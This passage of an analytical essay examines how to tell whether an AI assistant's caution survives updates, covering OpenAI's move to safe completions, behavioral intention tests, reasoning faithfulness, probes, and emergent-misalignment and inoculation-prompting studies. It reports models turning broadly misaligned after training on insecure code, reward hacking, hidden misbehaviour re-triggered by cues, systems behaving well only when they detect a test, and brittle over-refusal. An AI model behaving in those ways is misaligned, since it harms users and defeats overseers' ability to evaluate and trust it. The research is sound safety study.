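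Coarse labels can cause the same problem even when the world does not change. If the assessor records only that each version answered, and the new version's answers are worse, then "answered" leads to more harm under the new version. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows how little the label "did not refuse" can indicate about harm. A grading model judged refusal and harm separately. Among non-refusing replies to unsafe prompts, it labeled 62% as harmful when the researchers supplied no opening for the reply, 89% when they made the reply begin with "How", and only 1% when they used one other opening.

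### OpenAI's move from refusals to safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI described a change in its safety training that resembles the health assistant's update (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). The company had trained earlier models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse, which made them brittle. For example, o3, one of those earlier models, supplied the electrical details when the researchers asked how to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly.

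OpenAI trained GPT-5 to consider the safety of its own output. Early in training, the model learned from examples to choose between answering directly, giving high-level guidance without operational detail (a "safe completion"), and refusing with a reason and some alternatives. Later, during reinforcement learning, each reply it tried received a reward of h × s, where h is the reply's helpfulness and s is its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A reply could count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives.

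To use invented scores, a full answer that clearly violates the policy might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a refusal with useful alternatives might get 0.6. But a very helpful reply that breaks the policy slightly, with h = 1 and s = 0.5, gets 0.5, more than the curt refusal. The reward therefore allows some trade-off between helpfulness and compliance, even though the researchers describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy.

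OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. Under the earlier version, the model was supposed to refuse any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The test is now whether the reply would make harm materially easier, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". The model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should still refuse if a user says they intend to do harm, even when the information is harmless.

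Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The models in the first pair were intended to differ only in their safety training. The one with the new training was safer on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve good or bad ends, and about as safe on the others, though slightly less safe on malicious prompts about wrongdoing. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5 Thinking's safety score was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. But these two models differ in many other ways, so their comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the safety training.

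The failures also differed in severity on 620 prompts related to biological risks, where a grading model rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

One weakness of these scores is that the main safety grader checked replies against OpenAI's content policy, which was part of what had changed. An overview of car theft counts as safe under the new threshold, but the old policy required a refusal. The helpfulness scale has a similar problem. It gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition, so a model that replaces bare refusals with safety advice gains points whether or not the advice helps anyone.

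The human ratings are better evidence, since the raters did not see the policy. The raters judged 90% of GPT-5's replies safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and 90% compared with 87% in the controlled pair. These safety differences are smaller than the headline ones but go in the same direction. The raters also found the replies from the new training more helpful. In the controlled pair, they preferred those replies in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

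As with the health assistant, whether OpenAI's models kept their caution depends on how that caution is described. The description "It refuses requests for advice on wrongdoing" was closer to the old policy, and a model that now outlines car thieves' methods no longer fits it. But "It avoids giving people material help in doing harm" may fit both generations of models, and the newer one better.

The pyrotechnic question changed in the opposite direction, since o3 answered it and GPT-5 declined to give the details. The overall refusal rate may not reflect such changes, because opposite changes can cancel out. If an update turned 100 refusals into answers and 100 answers into refusals, the rate would stay the same, but D would count all 200 changes.

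The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached a less favorable conclusion when it compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model. Futurism reported that the group found harmful content in 63 of 120 responses from GPT-5 and 52 of 120 from GPT-4o. GPT-5 answered some requests about self-harm and eating disorders that GPT-4o had refused. According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), the group concluded that safe completion is worse than refusal at preventing unsafe outputs.

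The data are too weak to support that conclusion. If we treat the responses as independent, the gap of 9 percentage points has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could explain it. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also differ in much more than their safety training. But the individual replies are serious evidence against the claim that only the means of protecting users had changed. OpenAI answered that the test did not reflect its early October improvements. It separately reports that its October 3 update, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, cut the replies that fell short of its standards in such conversations by 65–80%.

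All of these tests measure outputs, and none tracked what users did afterward. Some graders estimated how likely a reply was to cause harm, but the results are evidence about the wide description only to the extent that those estimates were accurate.

The new kind of reply also did not become the norm everywhere. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that handle both images and text, found that the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completions, at an average of only 7.9%. Some developers would rather not change which requests a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that keeps the model refusing the same requests but adds explanations and alternatives to its refusals.

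By 2026, one narrow measure had moved back toward refusal. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%, on a set of tests in which people try to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra still lists "safely completing unsafe requests" and fewer unnecessary refusals among the model's improvements. If caution just means refusing, the cyberattack tests show that Astra was more cautious than Sol, but those tests alone don't show whether Astra gave users' safety more weight or was only harder to trick.

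### A changed value or a changed belief?

A rise in harms from 5.5 to 9 doesn't by itself show that the new health assistant has abandoned its caution. It might give users' safety as much weight as before and be wrong about what happens to people it turns away. Davidson explains an action by pairing something the agent favors with a belief about what will serve it, so a change in either can change the action. Applying this to an AI system is an inference from his theory, and "belief" here means, loosely, whatever estimate of the facts guides the system's outputs.

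Consider the 700 questions that the old version declined and the new one answers, assuming that b is zero. Suppose the assistant compares the danger of answering with the danger of declining, and answers if the extra danger is smaller than the amount it will accept for the sake of being useful. The old version estimates that answering adds half a percentage point to the risk of harm, and accepts no extra risk, so it declines. There are at least two ways for an update to reverse this:

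- The new version estimates that answering *lowers* the risk by 2 points. It still accepts no extra risk, and now it answers. Its belief has changed.
- The new version still estimates that answering adds half a point, but it now accepts up to 1 point for the sake of being useful, so it answers. Its value has changed, or at least the weight it gives to users' safety has.

The outputs are the same in both cases, so D and the number of harms are too. To tell the cases apart, an assessor could give the new version good evidence about the danger and see whether it still answers. If the system is told that answering adds half a point to the risk, it would go back to declining if its belief had changed, but would keep answering if it had come to accept more risk. It would decline in either case if told that answering adds 2 points. The assessor could estimate how much risk the system accepts by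 raising the stated risk step by step until the system stops answering.

The same test could show why the old version was cautious. A version concerned with danger should start answering if it is convinced that people it turns away come to harm more often than people it answers, while a version that merely avoided the topic would keep declining.

A system might have good reason to ignore such evidence. Anyone can type "studies show that answering is safer" into a chat window, and a well-trained assistant should not become less cautious because of it. The assessor would do better to put the evidence in the operator's instructions, which users can't edit, and to check separately that the system has taken it in.

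Other evidence is easier to collect but less decisive. The assessor could ask both versions how often people come to harm after being turned away. Different estimates would suggest a changed belief if those estimates guide the versions' outputs, which is hard to establish. The assessor could also compare their advice on an unrelated topic, such as electrical wiring. A new belief about drug websites shouldn't affect that advice, whereas less concern for users' safety probably would. Finally, the assessor could check the training records. If the developer raised the reward for helpfulness and added no new information about drugs, a changed weight is the more likely explanation.

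OpenAI's stated reasons are mostly beliefs about how best to prevent harm. Yuan and colleagues write that refusing outright suited early models, that newer models can handle prompts with more nuance, and that judging intent fails when users conceal it. But OpenAI also wanted more helpfulness for its own sake. In its post on the change, the company notes that a model can be safe if it refuses everything, and gives this as a reason to improve safety and helpfulness together. So OpenAI may have changed both its beliefs about safety and the weight it gave to helpfulness.

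These are the company's reasons, though, and a model need not share them. Published excerpts of the models' written reasoning suggest that both may have been following OpenAI's policy, and that the policy changed. Before refusing the blunter pyrotechnic request, o3 wrote that it had to refuse under the policy, and GPT-5's reasoning about the original request also depended on which category of forbidden content the request fell into. If such reasoning reflects what drives the outputs, the behavior may have persisted under the description "it follows the policy it was trained on". That would not settle whether either model was ever concerned for users' safety.

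OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. The same request can therefore get different replies depending on who sends it, so anyone computing D has to hold the user's risk status fixed. We'd expect this extra caution from a model that gives weight to danger, but equally from one that had only learned to respond to the flag. To tell which it is, an assessor could present a sign of danger that Astra's training did not cover and see whether Astra became more careful.

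## Does an AI system act under any description, and can we find out which?

An assessor who tries to tell a changed value from a changed belief assumes that the AI system treats some things as reasons. Davidson counted an event as an act only if it is intentional under some description, so if an AI system intends nothing, its refusals are not acts. Many descriptions of a refusal could still be true, but none would be the system's own. The assessor would have to choose one, much as a reporter chooses whether to describe a landslide as the closing of a road or the loss of a hillside.

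### Do language models intend anything?

Skeptics deny that an AI system acts under any description. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that on the default skeptical view, talk of a model's beliefs and desires is a category error that people make because they see machines as human. Milder skeptics accept such talk as a useful fiction.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the idea that language models, like photocopiers and printing presses, pass on content without creating any. Models write new sentences, but these may inherit their meaning from the human text they derive from. Lederman and Mahowald see a harder problem for this idea when a model makes up a name for something new, because the name has no earlier use from which to inherit a reference.

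A quicker skeptical argument, that language models only predict the next word, commits what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy". It mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete account of what the system does. Truman's defenders made a similar mistake when they said that he had merely signed a piece of paper. "It predicts the next word" may be a true narrow description of a chatbot's refusal, but a wider description may also be true.

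Those who take machine psychology seriously often argue that a state is a belief or an intention if it functions as one, whatever the system is made of. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) divide this function into representing the world and being disposed to act, and they find the evidence for representation strong. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They then trained a probe, a small separate program, to guess the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and the probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Millière and Buckner add that when researchers altered the model's internal state for one square, its next move changed to suit the altered board.

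Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have stable dispositions to act. They think models' behavior in games suggests the kind of planning that goes with beliefs and desires, but don't find the data decisive. Stability matters for the health assistant because a value is a disposition. If the assistant declined a question about ibuprofen but answered the same question when the user misspelled the drug's name, neither caution about the topic nor caution about the danger would explain its behavior well.

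In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Iwan Williams looks in language models for five features that philosophers attribute to intentions, and reaches a mixed verdict. As Friedman and Duede (2026) summarize these features in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, intentions have the function of making the world fit their content, can concern distant outcomes, can be abstract enough to carry out in many ways, commit the agent, and belong to a system of plans. Williams finds good evidence for the function and the abstraction, and some for distant outcomes, at least over about ten words.

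Commitment is more doubtful. A model writing a rhyming couplet may settle on "hat" as the last word before it writes the line, yet the rival word "cat" still influences the line. Williams takes this as evidence against commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind, and that it affects how they carry out plan A. They conclude that we can't tell whether a state is a commitment without also looking at how the system behaves in varied circumstances.

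Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we can ascribe beliefs and intentions to a chatbot without evidence about its internals. As Millière and Buckner describe their argument, we reliably recognize when somebody has answered a question, and the same practice leads us to say that chatbots answer questions. Answering makes sense only if the answerer has beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies us in saying that a chatbot answered also justifies us in ascribing them to it. Even if this argument works, it shows only that the health assistant has some intentions, not whether protecting users is one of them.

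A more modest view is that we may ascribe an intention to a system when doing so explains or predicts its behavior well. The usual worry is that this is too permissive, since "it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees" predicts a thermostat's behavior very well. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, accept a permissive view. They treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, including goal-directedness, planning and learning, which a system can have to different degrees. They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is a limited agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind.

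Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring such a profile. An evaluator would rate a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then average the five scores. Nobody has yet validated the method. It also measures how much a system behaves as if it had intentions, not what those intentions are. An assistant trying to protect users and one trying to protect its maker from lawsuits could both score 3.

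The assessor can make progress without settling whether chatbots have minds. "It protects its users" implies that the assistant will behave differently once its users are in no danger, whereas "it protects the company" does not. At most one of these predictions will come true, regardless of what the assessor thinks. So even if the assistant is no more an agent than a thermostat is, its outputs still depend on some circumstances and not others, which rules out some descriptions of its "reason". This is an inference from the debate, and a strict follower of Anscombe could object that it identifies a cause rather than a reason. But "value" here means a disposition, and attributing a disposition does not require much more than such a cause.

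### Which guarantee would change the reply?

Anscombe's man at the pump loses his reason to pump if the poison has gone inert. He also loses it if the household is certain to die anyway, say because someone has already poisoned the wine. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of intention on the second kind of case. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action it could have taken would have been just as good for it, had the outcome been certain to follow from that action too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway.

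The definition does not count side effects as intended. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. He did intend to get the money, since he would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get it anyway. By the same test, Anscombe's pumper who was only doing his job did not intend the poisoning. The lack of intent does not make either man innocent.

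For the health assistant, the condition is

EU(decline) ≤ EU(answer, with the outcome fixed as declining would have left it),

where EU is expected utility, the average score that the system gives to the results of a reply. Suppose that declining scores 0 and that answering earns 1 point for being useful. Four versions of the assistant subtract points from answering for different reasons. One subtracts 3 for danger to the user, another 3 for the company's legal exposure, and another 2 for each. The last subtracts 3 whenever drugs come up, whatever the consequences.

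The assessor now changes the circumstances. In one condition, a pharmacist checks each user's medicines before the user takes anything, but a regulator still fines the company for any drug advice its chatbot gives. In another, a new law protects the company from fines and lawsuits, but nobody checks the medicines. The number in each cell is the score for answering, and the assistant answers when that score is above 0.

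| What the assistant avoids | Normal conditions | User certain to be safe | Company certain to be safe | Both certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to the user | Declines (−2) | Answers (1) | Declines (−2) | Answers (1) |
| Liability | Declines (−2) | Declines (−2) | Answers (1) | Answers (1) |
| Both | Declines (−3) | Declines (−1) | Declines (−1) | Answers (1) |
| The topic | Declines (−2) | Declines (−2) | Declines (−2) | Declines (−2) |

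All four versions behave identically under normal conditions. An assessor who guaranteed only the user's safety would pick out the first version but could not tell the other three apart, and might wrongly conclude that the third had no concern for users.

Ward and colleagues refine the definition to cover agents with several reasons. An outcome also counts as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that together would make the alternative just as good, as long as no smaller part of the set would do. The third assistant therefore intends both to protect the user and to protect the company. The condition on smaller sets excludes side effects. For example, declining may also make chats shorter, but the set is sufficient without "short chats". An assessor may have many sets to check, since ten possible outcomes can be combined into 1,023 sets.

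A further refinement makes intention depend on the particular circumstances. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own picture of the world. If a user has thrown her ibuprofen away and the assistant knows it, she will be safe from the combination whatever the assistant writes. The assistant therefore cannot intentionally keep her safe from it, even if it generally declines for the sake of users' safety.

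That picture may be wrong. In one of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis doesn't know that the pedestrian is his uncle, so he does not intentionally kill his uncle. This is close to the case of Hamlet and Polonius.

Since nobody can easily inspect an AI system's picture of the world, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version of the definition. In this version, a system intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes what the system does. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always chooses the best option available, whatever an experimenter changes, and departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so. Real systems don't fully meet these conditions. A thermostat also passes the behavioral test, because it stops heating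 when the room is guaranteed to be warm. So the test can help show which description a system acts under, if it acts under one, but it can't show that the system acts under any description.

The test also can't find a description that the assessor never considered, because the assessor has to choose which outcomes to list and then guarantee them, one by one or together. If the assessor doesn't list the company's liability, an assistant that cares only about liability will look like one that avoids the topic.

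### GPT-4 and the ambulance

Ward and colleagues tried their behavioral test on GPT-4, then one of the leading models. A user wrote that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended a regular aspirin, unless they were allergic. Ward and colleagues took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical attention.

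The change suggests that the first reply depended on whether help was coming. But it fits "avoid liability" as well as "protect the user", since a company faces less legal risk from its chatbot's advice if paramedics are about to take over. The experimenters would have needed a guarantee that made the user safer without reducing the company's legal risk, or the reverse, to tell the two apart.

In another demonstration, the experimenters instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user suggested an apple instead. This result is easier to interpret because the experimenters had supplied the goal. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

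Ward and colleagues also report a case where the test went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once the user already knew how. The researchers offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence changed more than whether the user already knew how to make C-4.

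The same thing could happen with the health assistant. "A pharmacist checks every user's medicines" guarantees safety, but it also suggests a clinical setting in which frank talk about drugs is normal. An assessor could control for this with a sentence about a pharmacist who doesn't check anything. If the assistant starts answering after that sentence too, something other than the guarantee changed its reply.

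These demonstrations used single exchanges, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would have responded the same way. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 work on the safety and accountability of autonomous systems, describes a more systematic procedure for judging whether an agent acted intentionally in a past case. If the agent had enough agency in that case, the procedure computes an "intention quotient". A high quotient is evidence of intention and a low one is evidence against it. If the result is unclear, the procedure generates a fixed number of counterfactual scenarios and scores them too.

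Any such test needs a rule for deciding whether a reply has changed. Ward and colleagues counted a reply as changed if its meaning was different. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) makes the choice of rule explicit by first working out what kind of reply the model would have given in other circumstances, then deriving its words. Someone still has to choose the kinds of reply. If the kind is "refers the user to a pharmacist", the assistant's reply never counts as changed, and the test detects no intentions.

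### Asking the assistant "Why?"

Although asking the assistant why it declined would be much easier, its answer deserves less trust than the pumper's account of his purpose, which Anscombe did not simply accept. Developers train chatbots to give replies that people approve of, and "I declined for your safety" is an acceptable reply whatever actually produced the refusal.

Suppose an assistant concerned with safety would give this reason 95% of the time, and one concerned with liability would give it 90% of the time. An assessor who initially thought the two equally likely should, after hearing the reason, put the probability that the assistant is concerned with safety at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. Now suppose that if the user's safety were guaranteed, the first assistant would answer the user 80% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Seeing the assistant answer under that guarantee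 would raise the probability from 50% to about 89%. These figures are invented, but the stated reason would be weak evidence whenever both assistants had learned to give much the same one.

The written reasoning that many models produce before they reply is more promising, because it can influence the reply. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of how faithful such reasoning is, describes mixed earlier results. One study found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without such reasoning, although it tested only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful hints less than 2% of the time.

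If half the hints were harmful and half helpful, that model would acknowledge about 48% of them overall, which doesn't reflect how it treats either kind. The difference also means that a faithfulness score measured on one kind of influence may not apply to another. For example, a health assistant might reliably mention a user's attempt to trick it but never mention a line about lawsuits in its instructions.

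An assessor can test whether written reasoning affects an AI system's answer by editing the reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it to see how the answer changed. If the health assistant's reasoning mentions a risk of bleeding, the assessor could delete that sentence and let the assistant continue. If it now answers the question, the sentence probably contributed to the refusal. If it still declines, the sentence may have had no effect, or the assistant may have had the same concern without writing it down.

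### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also search a model's internal activity for something that precedes an output and guides it. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) did this with a Qwen coding model in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. Each prompt listed two to four small programming tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. The team found 122 attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier parts of the text, whose combined output encoded the model's next task.

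To read this signal, the researchers inserted it into a separate run of the same model, which had not seen the prompt, and asked what operation was being performed. The description matched the next task about 60% of the time when the signal came from the end of the preceding line of code, and over 90% of the time when it came from the indentation, three tokens (words or parts of words) before the model began the task. When they moved the signal from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same task in different code in up to 96% of cases.

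So the signal represented what the model was about to do but not how it would do it, much as "operating the pump" doesn't specify which arm the man uses. That makes it a good candidate for a description under which a model acts. But the prompts stated the tasks explicitly, and the readout showed the next step without its purpose. A similar readout from the health assistant might show that it was about to decline, which the assessor would learn a moment later anyway. The same heads gave informative readouts in ordinary chats, but these did not always match the replies.

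Sen Sharma and colleagues also found that the model seems to work out its goal repeatedly, by rereading the prompt and comparing it with the progress so far, rather than simply holding the goal in memory until it has finished. When they changed what a wider set of 250 heads read in the task list, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. They conclude that the signal counts as a goal on theories that let an agent retrieve a goal whenever it is needed, but not on theories that require a single state lasting throughout the action. A value could work in the same way, since a disposition need not be constantly active. The finding also gives the assessor a reason to keep the operator's instructions the same when comparing versions, because a new goal might otherwise come from the instructions rather than the update.

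Finding a state inside a model is easier than knowing how to label it. Friedman and Duede point out that a probe trained to detect truth might instead detect what experts widely believe, because the two labels fit nearly all the same sentences. Millière and Buckner describe probes that were trained on a set of statements and did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. A probe for "danger to the user" would face the same problem if the questions that endanger users are also the ones that expose the company to lawsuits. To find out which the probe detects, the assessor would need questions that carry one risk without the other, which the behavioral test also requires.

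Friedman and Duede therefore want to start with behavior. They give the example of belief and *acceptance*, which is treating something as true for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. Either could guide what a model writes, and current probes seem too coarse to tell them apart. Philosophers distinguish them by varying the evidence and the stakes, because belief responds to evidence, while acceptance also depends on the stakes. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools and amount of earlier conversation the model can see.

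Even if researchers label an internal state correctly, that state might not be a reason for anything the system does. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that six models from four families represented users' goals, even unstated ones, more reliably than they acted on them. Similarly, the health assistant could represent the danger to a user but decline for some other reason. To show that the danger mattered, researchers would have to suppress that representation and see whether the assistant stopped declining.

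### When the outputs stay the same

A value can also change while the outputs stay the same. An example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and collects a coin, normally at the far right. Ward and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which researchers trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and another with the coin in many places. On a normal level, both agents run to the right and get the coin. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of each agent, the first still ran to the end of the level, while the second took the coin and no longer headed for the end. By Ward and colleagues' test, getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's run, whereas the second agent intended to get it.

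Suppose the old health assistant declines 900 questions in 1,000 to protect users, and its developer trains the next version on advice from its lawyers. The new version declines the same 900 questions, in the same words, to avoid liability. D, the rate at which the two versions disagree, is zero. Users come to harm at the same rate, and every description of the outputs, narrow or wide, suggests that the value has persisted. But the assistant has abandoned its concern for users, and the change will become visible if a new law protects the company from lawsuits and the assistant starts giving dangerous advice.

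More testing of the same kind may not help. If one request in 10,000 would reveal the difference, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of containing no such request. If no current user mentions the company's legal position, a sample of any size will miss the difference.

Internal evidence could help here, because systems can reach similar results by different internal routes. In *Intention Collapse* (2026), three models were much more accurate on a set of math problems when they wrote out their reasoning. But compared with answering without such reasoning, a Mistral model was less uncertain internally before it answered, while a LLaMA model was more uncertain.

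*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with misaligned aims could behave as desired when doing so served those aims. If the system could recognize a test, even a well-designed guarantee might fail to reveal those aims.

For less devious systems, the assessor can write requests where the safest response for the user differs from the safest response for the company, and give them to both versions. The assessor has to test the old version before the developer retires it, because its logs will show that it declined 900 of 1,000 questions but may not show why.

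## Does the description attached to a behavior change what a model learns?

During training, the health assistant's developer could try to influence why it declines questions. For example, the developer could train two copies of the assistant on identical refusals, adding a note to one copy's data that the refusals protect users and a note to the other's that they protect the company. If the copies later behave differently in situations the training data never covered, the choice of description will have changed the model as well as the assessor's verdict.

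Since 2025, several teams have run experiments roughly like this, keeping the trained outputs fixed or nearly fixed and varying what surrounds them.

### Insecure code for a class

The best-known of these experiments is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and others. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, describes and extends it. The original team fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little more) on examples where a user asks for help with Python and the assistant supplies code with security holes. The user never asks for the holes, and the assistant never mentions them. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

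A control experiment used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for an educational purpose, such as a class. Models trained on this version showed no emergent misalignment in the original tests.

The edit changed what the model did as well as how its behavior could be described, so the difference in what it learned can't be attributed to the description alone. Giving people the flawed program they asked for is helping them, whereas slipping flaws into the program of someone who trusts you is sabotage. "It writes insecure code" is true in both cases, but "it sabotages the user's program" is true only in the original one. Similarly, a man pumping clean water and a man pumping poisoned water move their arms in the same way, but their acts differ in more than description.

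Dubiński and colleagues cast doubt on whether the control shows that a model learns from what its output does to the user, which would still make the control important. They trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found significant misalignment when the test prompts included cues from training, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The original tests missed this because they had no such cues. If the model had simply learned to help teachers, mentioning education should not have triggered the misalignment.

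### Announcing the bad behavior in advance

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) changed the framing but not the user's request. They added a sentence asking for the trait they didn't want the model to learn. They put this sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and removed it for testing.

In a simple experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the same math answers, written in Spanish and in all capital letters, but varied the instruction in the training prompts. When the prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When they included "You always capitalize your responses", it later answered in Spanish without the capitals.

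The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Models that learned to write insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in their training prompts showed much less misconduct elsewhere, although they still wrote insecure code when the sentence was removed. The wording mattered, since a sentence about code with subtle errors also worked, but a similar sentence that didn't mention errors failed, as did a meaningless string of symbols.

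This is weak evidence that models learn under descriptions, because opposite descriptions both reduced the misconduct. The educational requests presented the insecure code as innocent, while the "malicious, evil" prompt presented it as wicked. If the model had taken the description as an account of what it was doing, training it to write insecure code as an evil assistant should have increased the misconduct.

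A description can affect what a model learns even when it is inaccurate. Tan and colleagues also trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This produced some emergent misalignment, and the "malicious, evil" prompt reduced it, although such tastes aren't malicious. The researchers suggest that the model still learns malign intent from such data, and that the prompt accounts for that intent.

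They also offer a more general explanation, which is that the prompt makes the training data less surprising. A model that already expects bad code from an evil assistant has little to learn from seeing some, so training changes it less. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a mathematical model of this. In a simplified form,

change in the trait without the instruction = k × (level that training aims at − level under the instruction before training),

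where k is the share of the learning that carries over once the instruction is gone.

Suppose that a model writes insecure code 5% of the time by default and 80% of the time when told to, and that training pushes the rate to 100% under the instruction used. If k, the share of that increase that carries over to the default rate, is 0.9, training with the instruction to write insecure code adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 points to the default rate, which ends at 23%. With an irrelevant instruction, the model would start at 5%, so the default rate would gain 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 points and end at about 90%. These invented numbers show how a description could greatly affect what a model learns just by changing how often it writes insecure code before training.

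They also help interpret the failed prompts. If k were only 0.1, the irrelevant instruction would add less than 10 points, so almost any sentence would work as long as the researchers removed it afterward. The meaningless string did not work, which suggests that a change of context was not enough by itself in that experiment. With a low k, the traits that the developer wanted would also fail to carry over, so Wichers and colleagues try to keep their instructions simple.

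Anthropic has used the method in production training. A November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company examined reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that only works on the grader's tests. Learning to reward hack made the model misaligned in other areas too. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed reduced that misalignment by 75–90%. The study is closer to real training than the recorder solos are, and its framing is closer to the educational one because it permits the behavior without calling anyone evil.

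### The behavior comes back

Inoculation hides some of what a model has learned. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back broad misconduct in models they had inoculated against it. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern on three datasets, using prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt in form but were harmless or had the opposite meaning.

They also produced the pattern without attaching any description to the behavior. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a *fishing* trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained a model on insecure code mixed with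 ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it to put its answers in a Python template.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained smaller Qwen models on bad medical, financial, legal, security and sports advice, then measured the return of inoculated behavior.

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
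|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 8.7% (fishing-trip question) |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% (Python template) |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 43.3% (Python template) |
| Qwen 7B, bad advice with the "malicious, evil" prompt | 1.2% | 48.1% (the same prompt) |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because the teams used different cutoffs for misalignment. In all these studies, another model graded each answer for alignment from 0 to 100. Kwon and colleagues counted answers scoring below 30 as misaligned, while Tan and colleagues counted those below 50. Some of the 48.1% may also be obedience, since the prompt includes an instruction to be evil. But less direct prompts, such as one about unusual tips, also raised the rate.

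The fish recipes count against the view that the description of a behavior determines what a model learns. "Fish" doesn't describe poisoning as permitted, wicked or anything else. It was only a topic that happened to go with the poison in training, yet it was enough to separate the situations in which the model misbehaved from those in which it didn't.

An assessor could easily miss such a change. If an update added poisonous fish recipes to the health assistant's training data, the assistant might still seem concerned for users when answering ordinary test questions. The problem might first appear when someone asked about mercury in tuna.

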